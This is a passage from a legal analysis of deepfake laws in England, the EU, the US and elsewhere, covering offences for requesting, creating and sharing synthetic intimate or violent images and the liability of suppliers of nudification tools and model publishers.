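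Parties holding more than 80% of the seats in the Danish parliament backed the plan, and the draft set 1 July 2026 as its start date. But *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), from the EU advisory service IP Helpdesk, still described it as a draft on 1 June. In late August, Bailie also referred only to amendments Denmark had prepared, and noted continuing debate about whether copyright is the right framework and whether the new rights are needed.

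Members of both houses of the US Congress introduced the current NO FAKES Act in April 2025. The bill would give people a federal right to control "digital replicas", defined as highly realistic computer-generated representations that are readily identifiable as a person's voice or visual likeness. Its exceptions are more detailed than the reported Danish ones. They would cover news programmes that show a replica that is the subject of their report, as well as genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. They would not apply to replicas used to depict sexually explicit conduct.

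Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which took effect on 1 July 2024, lets people sue anyone who makes their voice or likeness available to the public knowing that they did not authorise the use. News, comment, satire and parody are exempt to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. That condition keeps the statute within constitutional limits but gives users little guidance, because they need to know First Amendment law to apply the exemption.

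Under any of these laws, the person who posted the councillor's video would probably call it satire. A court might accept this if the video made a recognisable point about the councillor's policies, but be more sceptical if it showed only a realistic death.

Likeness laws can also be too broad. Unlike laws on particular content, they apply to almost any realistic imitation, so they can cover an affectionate birthday video as well as a simulated murder. Civil remedies reduce this problem, since few people would sue over the birthday video, but they require the councillor to find the person responsible and pay for a lawyer.

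### Why laws on violent fakes have spread more slowly

Legislators have found it easier to explain what is wrong with sexual fakes than with violent ones. HateAid's *Expertise zur Kriminalisierung sexualisierender Deepfakes* (2026), an expert opinion from a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, treats sexual fakes as an indirect sexualised assault on the person's body. In this view, they mainly violate sexual self-determination, and the deception is usually secondary. There is less agreement about what is wrong with a violent fake, which may be a threat, a lie, an insult or a piece of fiction.

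Many legislatures could also extend existing offences covering real intimate images to fakes. They often have no similar offence to extend for violent imagery, because publishing real footage of a killing is often lawful and sometimes important journalism. A ban limited to fakes would treat an invented killing more severely than a recorded one. Supporters of such a ban usually reply that only real footage informs the public about an actual event.

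European law has widened the difference. EU member states have until June 2027 to meet minimum standards on sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, according to Bailie. The directive that sets those standards has no matching provision for fake images of violence.

Poor data may be another reason. In an answer published by the Bundestag, the German government said it had no information beyond public sources on how many manipulated or artificial images and recordings had violated people's rights since 2020. It explained that police statistics largely follow the offences in the criminal code. If no specific offence covers these cases, the police do not count them separately, which makes it harder to show that such an offence is needed.

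Germany has nevertheless debated a general deepfake offence. A draft that reached the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, in 2024 would punish spreading realistic AI-manipulated images or audio that violate the depicted person's personality rights. According to Teichmann (2025), in *Strafrechtlicher Persönlichkeitsschutz vor Deepfakes*, the maximum sentence would be two years, or five in serious cases, and there would be exceptions for legitimate interests such as art, science and satire. The councillor's video could fall under this offence even without a threat.

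Supporters of a general offence can point to non-sexual harms. Härtlein (2025), in *Täuschend echt, strafrechtlich relevant*, examines fake advertising, identity theft in video conferences and live deepfakes in court hearings. Another argument relies on the constitutional right to physical integrity, which Verfassungsblog's *Recht auf körperliche Unversehrtheit* proposes extending to the "digital body" because deepfakes reduce people to objects of violent fantasies. The analogy explains why a simulated killing can feel like an attack on the person depicted, but it is less convincing as a legal rule, because an image causes no physical injury and the same reasoning could apply to a violent novel about a real politician.

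Opponents answer that existing law is sufficient. Some German lawyers hold this view, according to a Universität Würzburg statement on a later draft by the Federal Ministry of Justice, but the statement argues that they underestimate how digital manipulation differs from older kinds of abuse. The councillor's case partly supports the statement, because a single upload without a message can fall outside the rules on threats, harassment and defamation. The case also shows that the worst versions, such as a video sent to the victim with a threat, are already criminal.

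The stronger objection is about free speech. Political art has long shown rulers dying violently, and an offence based on "rights of personality" gives artists little idea of what is allowed. A narrower offence would be easier to defend. It could cover publishing a lifelike depiction of an identifiable living person being killed or tortured, without consent and intending to frighten or seriously distress that person or their family, and exempt news, art and satire. The councillor's video would then be criminal if the evidence showed that intent, even though it contained no explicit threat. In the United States, even this offence might fail under *Stevens* unless the video amounted to a true threat. A civil likeness claim is more realistic there, although the First Amendment would limit that too.

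## Deciding what the user did: asking, making, keeping or sharing

Most countries that have legislated against synthetic intimate images punish people who share them. They differ on whether to punish people who only ask for an image, make one or keep one. A user can do all four within a minute, and each may be a separate offence with its own penalty.

### Offences and maximum sentences

The table gives the longest prison sentence for each act when the image shows an adult who has not consented. It relies mainly on Bailie's comparison. A dash means that Bailie lists no specific offence, though general rules on blackmail or complicity may still apply. Some offences also require harm or a particular motive.

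| Jurisdiction | Requesting | Creating | Possessing or viewing | Sharing | Threatening to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 6 months | 6 months | — | 6 months, or 2 years with a harmful or sexual purpose | 2 years |
| United States (federal) | — | — | — | 2 years | 18 months |
| Florida | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years, if the person intends to promote the image maliciously | 5 years, if malicious | — |
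| Texas | — | 1 year | — | 1 year | 6 months, if meant to coerce, extort, harass or intimidate |
| South Korea | — | 7 years | 3 years | 7 years | — |
| Australia (federal) | — | Only as an aggravating factor in sharing | — | 6 years, or 7 if the sender also made or altered the image | — |
| New South Wales | — | 3 years | — | 3 years | 3 years |
| Victoria | — | 3 years | — | 3 years | 3 years |
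| Canada | — | — | — | 10 years | 10 years, in certain circumstances |
| Netherlands | — | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | — |
| Ireland | — | — | — | 7 years | 7 years |
| EU minimum standard, due by June 2027 | — | Only if publication follows | — | Maximum of at least 1 year | Maximum of at least 1 year |

These maximums are hard to compare because each country fits new offences into its own scale of sentences. South Korea's maximum for creating an image is fourteen times England's, but typical sentences may not differ by the same factor.

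American federal law punishes threats to publish fake intimate images slightly less severely than threats to publish real ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, threatening to publish a real intimate image of an adult carries up to two years in prison, compared with 18 months for a digital forgery. For forgeries of minors, the maximum is three years for publishing and 30 months for threatening to publish.

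South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the table that expressly punishes watching. Its offence can apply to a member of a private chat group who streams a fake of a former classmate without saving it. A ban on possession alone might miss that person. The argument for punishing viewers is that an audience encourages people to make these images. But a victim may need to watch a fake to find out what someone has posted, and a friend may open a link without knowing what it shows. The friend would probably have a defence, because South Korean criminal law normally requires that the accused knew the relevant facts. A drafter who copies the offence should expressly exempt victims and those helping them. In the United States, a similar ban would have to take account of the constitutional protection for keeping obscene material at home.

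### Creating and requesting in English law

Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* contains both English offences. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought them into force on 6 February 2026. The creation offence, section 66E, applies even if the maker never shows the image to anyone. The request offence, section 66F, applies to people who get someone else to make the image. Lord Pannick, a member of the House of Lords, argued that the request offence was necessary because the makers are often abroad, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025).

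A person can commit the request offence by asking for a fake intimate image, in general or specific terms, or by asking that such an image, if made, include or leave out something in particular. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes on Commons Amendments* (2025) give the example of a person who replies to an offer to make fakes of a woman by asking for them to show a particular sexual act.

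The request does not have to be in words. Examples in the notes include a nod, a thumbs-up, a "like" on a message offering an image, and sending the money requested in the offer. If members of a forum vote on what an image should show, each person who votes for an option commits the offence. Someone who only encourages a maker who has already decided to go ahead does not commit it.

Consent to a request depends on who receives it. A woman who lets her partner ask one digital artist for a synthetic nude of her has not agreed to have the request posted publicly on a forum.

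Both offences have a defence of reasonable excuse. Baroness Owen, the Conservative peer who campaigned for the offences, tried to remove it because she feared that courts would interpret it more widely than Parliament intended. Parliament kept the defence, but the accused must prove the excuse on the balance of probabilities. The government expects the accused to manage this only in very rare cases, and considers it extremely unlikely if the image shows sexual activity. Ministers must publish a review of the defence by February 2028, two years after the offences came into force.

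### Whether typing a prompt is a request

Section 66F is narrower than everyday language, in which a prompt is a request. It requires a request that is either "directed to a particular person or persons" or available to one or more persons, and an AI system is not a person in English law.

Several commentators assume that section 66F covers prompts. Mills & Reeve's *What does the law have to say about Grok, digital undressing* (2026) concludes that the section would apply to Grok's user whether the user or Grok created the pictures on X. DLA Piper's *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'* (2026) emphasises that the offence is complete even if nobody produces the image. That is correct when one person asks another, but it does not establish that a machine can receive a request.

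The UK technology secretary also took a broad view, saying in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons* (Kendall, 2026) that people commit an offence if they "create – or seek to create" such content. But the words "seek to create" are not in the Act, and a minister's statement made after a law has passed is weak evidence of what Parliament meant.

The history of the offence suggests that Parliament had human makers in mind. When Baroness Owen and her allies proposed a soliciting offence, they explained in the UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* that potential defendants may "solicit another" to create the image. All the examples in the government's notes on the final wording also involve people.

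A prosecutor's chances probably depend on where the user typed the prompt:

- **A public post addressed to Grok on X.** Other users can read the request, so it is available to people generally. Section 66F does not say that those people must be the ones who make the image, so the offence probably applies.
- **A private prompt to a hosted service.** "Person" in an English statute normally includes a company, and the operator may be able to read the prompt. A prosecutor could argue that the user directed the request to the operator, or at least made it available. The defence could reply that the user gave an instruction to software and did not expect anyone at the company to see it. This case could go either way.
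- **A prompt to an open-weight model on the user's own computer.** Nobody else receives it, so section 66F almost certainly does not apply.

English law on offensive messages shows that legislators can choose whether an offence requires a recipient. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Communications Offences* explains that the offence in the Communications Act 2003 is complete when someone sends the message over a public network, whether or not another person receives it. The older offence in the Malicious Communications Act 1988 requires sending the message to another person. Section 66F falls between the two because it mentions persons, but a request can be "available" to them without anyone having read it.

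In England, a prompt that does not count as a request is also not a criminal attempt to create the image, at least for images of adults. The Criminal Attempts Act 1981 covers only attempts at offences that the Crown Court can try, and only magistrates' courts can try the offence of creating such images.

By contrast, a person who submits a prompt for a pseudo-photograph of a child could be guilty of an attempt even if the system refuses, because the Crown Court can try the offence of making one. It would be no defence that the safeguards made success impossible.

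When the system produces an image, the meaning of "request" matters less because the user has probably created that image. A person who instructs an image generator is like a photographer, who takes a picture even though the camera does the optical work. The comparison is imperfect because the generator determines many more of the details than a camera does. But if users of AI tools did not "create" their images, the offence would exclude much of the conduct that led the government to bring it into force.

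### One prompt, four endings

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of an adult colleague to a hosted image generator and privately asks for a realistic nude of her, knowing that she has not agreed. The table gives his likely liability, and "unsettled" marks points on which no court has ruled authoritatively.

| What happens next | England and Wales | United States (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | South Korea |
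|---|---|---|---|
| The system refuses | Request offence, if a private prompt counts as a request (unsettled) | No offence | Possibly an attempt to create (unsettled) |
| The system generates the image but blocks it | Probably creation (unsettled) | No offence | Creation, or an attempt (unsettled) |
| He receives the image and deletes it | Creation | No offence | Creation, and probably viewing |
| He receives the image and posts it | Creation and sharing | Publication, if the harm requirement and other elements are met | Creation and distribution |

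If an AI system refuses a prompt, English prosecutors can charge only the request offence. South Korea's statute on sexual crimes punishes attempts, so liability there depends on whether submitting a prompt is enough to begin the crime. A court could reasonably decide that it is, because the user has nothing further to do. The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not cover attempts, and the United States has no general federal offence of attempt.

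In England, the hardest case is an image that the service blocks. Many services check a picture after generating it, so a complete file may exist briefly before the filter removes it. Because the offence counts stored data as an image, the user has arguably created an image without ever seeing it. The user could argue that creating an image implies some control over the result, but the statute does not expressly require control. If the system stops generating halfway, when the picture is still mostly noise, there may be no image.

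Deleting the picture does not undo the English or South Korean creation offence, though it may reduce the sentence and make the case harder to prove. The man has still committed no offence under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, but state law may apply. Florida, for example, punishes generating the image with up to five years in prison.

Posting the image creates liability in all three countries. In England, the basic sharing offence carries a maximum sentence of six months, according to Solicitors Journal's *Insufficient protection for victims of 'deepfake' media*, but the maximum rises to two years if the man posts the image to humiliate his colleague.

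The result may be different if the user sends an image to one friend. English law treats showing or giving an image to one other person as sharing. The American Act does not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service points out that a court could decide that a single email or direct message is not publication. At least one federal court has interpreted publishing more broadly under a different section of the same communications statute, so this question is also unsettled.

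### What EU law requires of users

Directive (EU) 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states at minimum to criminalise making sexual material accessible to the public without consent, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Producing or altering an image counts only if the person then makes it public, so states need not punish someone who makes an image and then deletes it. They also need not punish everyone who sends such an image in a private message.

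The directive describes manipulated material as making it appear that someone is "engaged in sexually explicit activities". A fake of a person merely standing naked may not fit those words, so national legislators who want to cover the typical output of a nudification app should mention nudity expressly. They can also go further in other ways, as the Netherlands does by punishing production and possession.

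The AI Act separately bans use, but only by deployers whose purpose is to produce the prohibited material. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), this ban applies whether or not the system was designed for that purpose. A deployer can breach it by bypassing the safeguards of an ordinary image generator, but not by using a poorly protected system for lawful work.

The exclusion of accidental output protects an advertising agency that asks for a beach scene featuring a particular model and receives a nude of her. If an employee then runs the same prompt 20 more times and saves the results, the output is much harder to call accidental.

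The paragraph about purpose limits this ban to deployers, although Article 5 refers to "the use of an AI system" without saying who the user must be. The AI Act's definition of "deployer" excludes people who use a system in the course of a "personal non-professional activity". Another article separately exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their use is purely personal.

The ban therefore does not cover a man who makes a fake nude of his colleague at home for himself, even if his purpose is clear. Someone who sells such images on commission is probably a deployer, because the activity is a business.

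A person who makes a fake at home and posts it for free is harder to classify. Under EU data protection law, publishing personal data to an unlimited audience online is not a purely personal activity, and a regulator could apply the same reasoning under the AI Act. But the Act classifies people by how they used the system, not by what happened to the output, and someone who posts without pay is hard to describe as professional. Most individual abusers are therefore probably outside the ban on use. They are still subject to national criminal law, though member states differ on how far it covers unshared images.

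### Whether to punish creation without sharing

Baroness Owen's main argument for the English creation offence was that an image can threaten someone before anybody shares it. She described a woman who discovers that her partner has made sexual deepfakes of her. He may never say he will post them, but she knows he can. The minister, Lord Ponsonby, replied that prosecutors could usually also charge a threat or another imprisonable offence, and that a fine was enough for creation alone.

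Two survivors, Jodie and Sophie, called the proposed fine insulting, and Sophie said it would not have deterred the man who targeted her. Baroness Owen also asked why taking a real intimate photograph without consent should carry a prison sentence when creating a fake should not, and Parliament eventually allowed prison sentences for both.

Her comparison is persuasive about consent but less so about privacy, because a hidden camera records a person's actual body while a fake invents one. Baroness Owen cited research by the charity Internet Matters in which teenagers considered sexual deepfakes worse than abuse involving real images, partly because the victim may not know about the image and the maker may be anonymous. That research is evidence of how teenagers see the harm, but it does not measure the harm itself.

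The main objection to criminalising an unshared image is that it can be close to a private fantasy. If a man makes a picture of a woman, looks at it once and deletes it, she may never know, and it is hard to identify an injury to her. Section 66E would not cover a sketch in a drawer, though it might express the same fantasy. Supporters can answer that a lifelike file is more dangerous than a sketch because someone can copy it or mistake it for a photograph. This answer is weaker once the maker has deleted the file.

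Proving who generated an image is another problem. The Law Gazette notes that investigators need user identifiers, prompt histories and IP addresses from the platform. It describes private generation as exceptionally difficult, and perhaps impossible, to detect if the user never shares the result. Most cases will probably begin when a victim finds the image or when police search a device for another reason. The offence is still useful in those cases because it lets police act before the image spreads.

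More systematic enforcement would require providers to keep prompts and search them for signs of crime. That would expose lawful requests too, including those of consenting couples and people who use image generators to explore their sexuality. Refused prompts are the weakest reason for such monitoring, since nobody received an image. A legislature that wants to punish refused prompts should state that a "request" includes an instruction to software. For images of adults, it would be more proportionate to punish completed creation and leave refused prompts to the provider's own rules, unless the prompts form part of stalking or another offence.

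No conviction figures can yet show whether the English offences work. The offences apply only to conduct since February 2026, and prosecutors can have up to three years to start a case, so early totals would be a poor guide. Later figures will also be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the law deters people or that the police rarely find the images. Many defendants may also face charges for sharing, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of the creation offence.

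Young offenders are a further reason for restraint. A 15-year-old who makes a fake nude of a classmate may see it as a joke, but will usually fall under the much harsher law on child sexual abuse material. Prosecution guidance quoted in the Youth Justice Legal Centre's *CPS guidance youth produced sexual imagery* says that children may not realise how serious their communications are, and that prosecutors should give significant weight to a suspect's age and maturity. It adds that prosecution may be appropriate in cases involving exploitation, grooming or bullying.

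That discretion helps, but it leaves families and schools unsure what will happen. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by providing a warning or a supervised programme for a child's first offence if the child has not shared the image or used it to threaten anyone. The classmate would still need protection, and the child would still have to delete every copy.

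## Deciding whether the maker or supplier of the tool is liable

Police may never find the person who uses a nudification app, but the company selling it is easier to find because it has to advertise and take payments. Several legislatures have therefore made suppliers liable too. Defining the tool is difficult, because software that can make a fake nude image of a colleague may also remove a lamp post from a holiday photograph. The English offence depends on what the tool is for. The EU ban covers tools intended to produce prohibited material, and also general tools that predictably produce it if the provider has not taken adequate steps to prevent this.

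### The English offence on nudification tools

Section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, inserted by the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, came into force on 29 June 2026. It covers people who build or modify a "thing" for use as a generator of purported intimate images, and people who provide or offer to provide one. A thing includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service", so the section covers a website that runs the software on its own computers as well as an app that users download. A generator can be something that only helps to create the images, so the offence extends to components that do not work alone.

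The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the supplier made or supplied the tool for that use. The prosecutor does not have to prove what the supplier privately intended. The product's name, its advertisements, its sample pictures and the supplier's response to complaints could all be relevant. If a website advertises that it can undress anyone, calling it a fashion tool in the terms of use will not help the supplier much.

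A tool can be covered even if making fake nudes is not its main function. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister who introduced the offence, told the House of Lords that it applies "irrespective of whether that is a primary purpose", according to Parallel Parliament. A photo app with fifty ordinary filters can therefore be a generator if it also has one that removes clothes. But the ability to produce such images should not be enough on its own, because then the words "for use as" would add nothing and the offence would cover most modern photo editors.

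The definition also covers tools that generate consensual images, as ministers confirmed when explaining the proposal to the opposition in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026). A company that helps adult performers make synthetic nudes of themselves therefore falls within the offence and, as a defence, must prove that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person depicted. The word "all" makes this defence demanding, so a company that checked every customer's identity but ignored complaints might still fail. A tool that can only produce images of invented adults is outside the offence.

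The maximum sentence is three years in prison, an unlimited fine or both. An offender sentenced to at least 12 months must also register with the police as a sex offender. Separate defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, is non-statutory guidance for police and does not bind courts.

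### People who make a tool for themselves

The offence of making a generator does not require the maker to share it, although Hanson and Levitt wrote that the ban would target those who design and supply the tools rather than individual users. Suppose a man trains an add-on file on photographs of a colleague so that he can generate nudes of her on his own computer. He has probably made a generator, an offence that carries up to three years in prison. Creating a nude of her carries only six months, whether he uses his own generator or somebody else's website.

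The heavier sentence has some logic, because the file can produce any number of pictures and the offender could pass it on. But the result fits badly with the ministers' explanation. A drafter who wants to reach only suppliers should limit the offence to making a tool with a view to supplying it.

Possessing a tool for making images of adults is not an offence. Baroness Bertin proposed an amendment to extend the ban to these tools. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Levitt objected that it might cover a user who downloaded a tool as code but not one who used the same tool through a website, and added that the creation offence already applies to both. Her objection is reasonable, although the offence of making a generator makes a similar distinction between someone who trains a file at home and someone who uses a website.

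### Hosts, app stores and company officers

Section 66K protects internet services that only carry or store other people's material. It defines an "internet service provider" as anyone providing a service over the internet, so the protection is not limited to broadband companies. A site where users share models does not commit the offence by storing a generator that a user uploaded, if the site did not know what the file was and promptly removes it or disables access once it finds out.

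This protection depends on actual knowledge, so it gives a host little reason to look for generators before someone reports one. It also covers only storage and transmission, and an app store that reviews an app, recommends it and takes a share of the price arguably supplies it too. A company offering its own generator cannot use the protection, because no user provided the software.

When a company commits the offence with the "consent or connivance" of a director, manager or similar officer, that person is also guilty. An officer who approves the launch of a nudification app would be liable, and one who knew about it and deliberately ignored it probably would be too. An officer who carelessly failed to read a warning probably would not be, because section 66L, unlike some other British statutes, does not mention neglect. Engineers are not on the list of officers, but they may be directly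 liable for making the tool.

The offence also applies to British nationals and companies acting abroad. Baroness Bertin objected that it would not cover foreign apps, and Baroness Levitt accepted that prosecutors usually need to show a connection with the UK.

### The offence on tools for child sexual abuse material

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* will make it an offence to make or adapt a thing for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The images include pseudo-photographs and most of the drawings and cartoons that English law calls "prohibited images". The offence, in section 46A, has a maximum sentence of five years. In late August the provision was still listed as not in force.

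Consent is irrelevant to these images, so taking reasonable steps to ensure it is not a defence. People accused of possessing or supplying a generator have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Someone who received a generator without asking for it has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The protections for internet services and the rule on company officers are almost the same as those for section 66I. Parliament passed equivalent offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland, whereas section 66I applies only in England and Wales.

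The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that the offence was created because making abuse images with AI was already illegal, but the models used to make them were not. Offenders train ordinary AI models further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation found one anonymous webpage with links to models for generating images of 128 named victims.

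According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for this purpose. The statute does not expressly exempt developers. Their protection comes from the words "made or adapted for use", which do not cover an ordinary image generator merely because someone can misuse it. Unlike section 66I, section 46A does not specify whose view of the tool's use matters. A court would probably look at what the maker was trying to achieve, using evidence such as the training images and any instructions supplied with the file.

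Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's online safety, complained that the government had narrowed her original proposal to files "deliberately and exclusively" created for child abuse imagery. The statute does not contain the word "exclusively", so the offence could still cover a model adapted for both lawful pornography and abuse images. But she was right that it leaves out general systems with poor safeguards. Her amendment would have required online services to assess and address the risk of people using them to create such material. The Lords rejected it by 145 votes to 121, after the government argued that it would duplicate the Online Safety Act.

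### The EU's test for providers

The EU ban covers general systems with poor safeguards. The EU added two prohibited practices to Article 5(1) of the AI Act, which have applied since 2 December 2026. Point (ba) concerns realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, including pornographic performances, except where national law recognises a "without right" defence. According to the preamble, that exception can cover police work and testing whether a system complies with the ban.

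Article 5(1a) bans a provider from putting a system on the market or into service in either of two situations. The first is when the system's intended purpose is to generate the prohibited material. The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including any use described in its instructions, advertisements and technical documents, so a provider's own marketing can prove that it broke the ban.

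The second situation does not depend on what the provider wanted. An authority has to establish that:

- the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing features make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome";
- users can obtain it without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

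"Reproducible" should exclude an output that nobody can obtain again. The condition about technical modification should protect a provider whose system produces nudes only after a skilled user has retrained it, but not one whose system produces them when a user rewords the prompt. The third condition has two parts, so a provider that filters prompts well but ignores reports of misuse may still breach the ban. What makes safeguards adequate is a separate, more technical question.

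Under Recital 12, the ban does not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate such material. A developer can build and test a capable model privately, and the ban applies once the developer supplies a system. In England, making a nudification tool can be an offence before anyone else receives it.

### How the EU text took shape

The European Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus, published in November 2025, was meant to simplify the AI Act and did not include this ban. Spain proposed one in the Council of the European Union, where member states' governments negotiate. In comments to the Council in February 2026, Belgium supported the aim but did not want it to delay the other amendments, and was waiting for the Council's lawyers to assess the proposal. Finland opposed adding prohibited practices because this would make the law less predictable and push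 its adoption closer to August, when much of the AI Act was due to apply.

Ireland supported a ban on systems that "enable" the generation of the material, but warned that careless drafting could have unintended consequences. Its own word "enable" could cover almost any capable photo editor, because someone could use one to make a fake nude. Slovenia was concerned about duplicating existing EU laws.

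The European Parliament's position, adopted in March, would have exempted systems with effective safety measures. The final text instead makes the absence of adequate safeguards part of the definition of the second prohibited situation. This probably helps providers of general systems, because an authority has to show that the safeguards were inadequate, whereas a provider claiming an exemption would normally have to show that it qualified. The final text is stricter on dedicated nudification systems, because a provider that intends to produce non-consensual material cannot avoid the ban by adding a filter.

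The final text also addresses the concern about duplication by still allowing criminal prosecution and national remedies that protect people's image and privacy.

### The maximum EU fine

The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is normally €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €1 billion is €70 million.

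Article 99(6) of the AI Act caps fines for small and medium-sized enterprises at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is lower, while other companies face whichever is higher. A small firm with a turnover of €10 million can therefore be fined at most 7% of that, or €700,000, instead of €35 million. A small subsidiary of a large group usually doesn't qualify, because the EU's definition of a small enterprise counts the staff and turnover of linked companies.

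The lower maximum fine makes more sense for a start-up with an inadequate filter than for a dedicated nudification business, which may be small and very profitable. An order to withdraw the product is likely to matter more to such a business than the fine, and in England its owners could go to prison. A drafter could keep the lower maximum for the safeguards test and remove it for systems intended to produce the prohibited material.

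### Four suppliers under both laws

The table assumes that the tool can produce realistic intimate images of real adults. The entries are interpretations of the wording, not court rulings.

| Supplier | England and Wales (section 66I) | European Union (AI Act ban) |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated nudification app | Covered, unless the supplier proves it took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use | Banned, unless the provider designed it for consensual use and has adequate safeguards |
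| General image generator | Probably not covered if it has good safeguards; unsettled if it has poor ones | Banned if the material is foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards are inadequate |
| Publisher of open weights for a general model | Probably not covered | Weights alone are probably outside the ban; a complete system can be covered |
| Author of an add-on trained on one real adult | Covered if the circumstances show that it is for intimate images | Probably outside the ban if a hobbyist shares only the file |

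The app is the easiest case. Its provider might claim that it is intended only for consenting people, but an authority could cite its advertising as evidence against this. Even if the claim were true, the EU's second test would still apply, because it is easy to foresee that customers will upload pictures of people who have not consented. A consent checkbox is unlikely to be enough under either law.

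The two laws differ most on general image generators. If a company offers one for making advertisements and illustrations, learns that thousands of users are making nudes of real people with it, and does nothing, the EU ban probably applies. An English prosecutor would have to argue that, once the company knew about this use and left the service unchanged, a reasonable person would think it was supplying a generator of intimate images. The phrase "all the circumstances" allows that argument, but a court may be reluctant to infer a tool's purpose from how customers use it. The case would be much stronger if the company also advertised a mode for sexual content featuring real people.

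An add-on file trained on ordinary photographs of an actress can put her face into a film poster or a pornographic scene. In England, a reasonable person would consider the add-on's title, its sample pictures and where the author posted it. An add-on shared on a forum for celebrity nudes is probably covered even if every training picture showed her fully dressed, because it facilitates the creation of such images when someone combines it with a suitable model.

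In the EU, the person who made the add-on may avoid the ban because the file may not be an AI system and because the AI Act's rules on placing products on the market apply to commercial activity. Supplying something free can still be commercial, for instance if it promotes a paid service, but a hobbyist who only posts a file is hard to describe as a business. The operator of a website that lets visitors generate pictures with the add-on is much more likely to be the provider of an AI system.

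If the add-on were trained on images of a child, and its author had made it for creating abuse images, the author and anyone who knowingly kept a copy could be prosecuted under section 46A once that section is in force.

### Whether model weights are a "thing" or an "AI system"

In English law, a file of weights is a "thing" because it is information in electronic form, even though it cannot produce a picture without other software. Only the purpose test could protect a publisher of general-purpose weights.

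A publisher's liability depends on what it releases and how it describes it. Model weights published with a research paper and a list of varied uses are probably not "for use" as a generator of intimate images. They probably are if the publisher fine-tunes the model on pornography and recommends it for making nudes of celebrities. The defence of taking all reasonable steps is difficult for publishers of open weights, who cannot supervise how people use the model after downloading it. They can still remove sexual images from the training data and test the model before releasing it.

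Recital 97 of the original AI Act treats a model as one component of an AI system, which also needs others, such as a user interface. The new ban applies only to systems, so it probably doesn't cover weights alone. The publisher of the weights may have separate duties under the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Relying heavily on this distinction is risky for publishers. Many release the weights with software that runs them, a simple interface or an online demonstration, and an authority could reasonably treat the whole package as a system. The AI Act exempts some free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not from the prohibitions in Article 5. Recital 12 of the EU's amending regulation also mentions "open-source releases" when discussing which corrective measures are reasonable, so the legislature evidently expected the ban to cover some of them.

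The condition about "significant technical modification" will matter most for these releases. Retraining a model on thousands of sexual images seems significant, but changing one setting to switch off a filter does not, even though it means editing the software. A low-rank add-on is harder to classify because creating one takes some skill, while downloading and applying one may take only a few clicks. Significance is better judged by what an ordinary user has to do. If suitable add-ons are widely available, a provider of a complete system should expect people to use them.

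Someone who builds a nudification website from an open-weight model becomes the provider of that website's system and is responsible for its intended purpose. This rule covers the most common commercial misuse without treating the model's original publisher as the operator of every service built on the model. It does not cover private use on home computers, where only the publisher could have limited what the model could do.

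### Tool laws and lawsuits in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish intimate images and requires platforms to remove the images, but it does not prohibit the tools. States have started to regulate the tools, mainly through civil law.

California's Assembly Bill 621, which took effect in January 2026, strengthened an existing right to sue over sexual deepfakes. It extends liability to those who knowingly facilitate or recklessly aid the creation or disclosure of such images, and lets public prosecutors bring civil cases. A business that keeps providing services to a deepfake pornography site after receiving evidence of violations can also be liable. This puts pressure on payment companies and web hosts, which a court can reach more easily than an anonymous operator abroad. For malicious violations, the maximum damages a victim can claim without proving financial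 loss rose from $150,000 to $250,000.

A Minnesota bill introduced in 2025 more directly targeted access to the tools. It would require operators to prevent people in Minnesota from using their nudification functions or face civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Penalties that large would give operators subject to the law a strong reason to block all users in the state. The bill may since have become law, possibly in a different form, so suppliers would need to check its current status.

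Without waiting for a law on tools, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudification websites in August 2024. The sites had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The city used California's unfair competition law, which lets public lawyers sue businesses for breaking other laws, including those on deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. By mid-2025, ten of the sites were offline or no longer accessible in California. One company, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and stop operating such sites.

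These results suggest that authorities can disrupt suppliers even without a specific ban. They do not show how many users gave up rather than moving to another site, and operators can reopen under a new name. The approach works best against businesses whose advertising shows what they are selling. It would be harder to prove that the supplier of a general image generator was breaking those laws.

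### Whether Section 230 protects a company's own model

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". It is the main reason Americans usually cannot sue a social network over what its users post. It does not protect anyone from federal criminal law, but it can block civil claims and state prosecutions.

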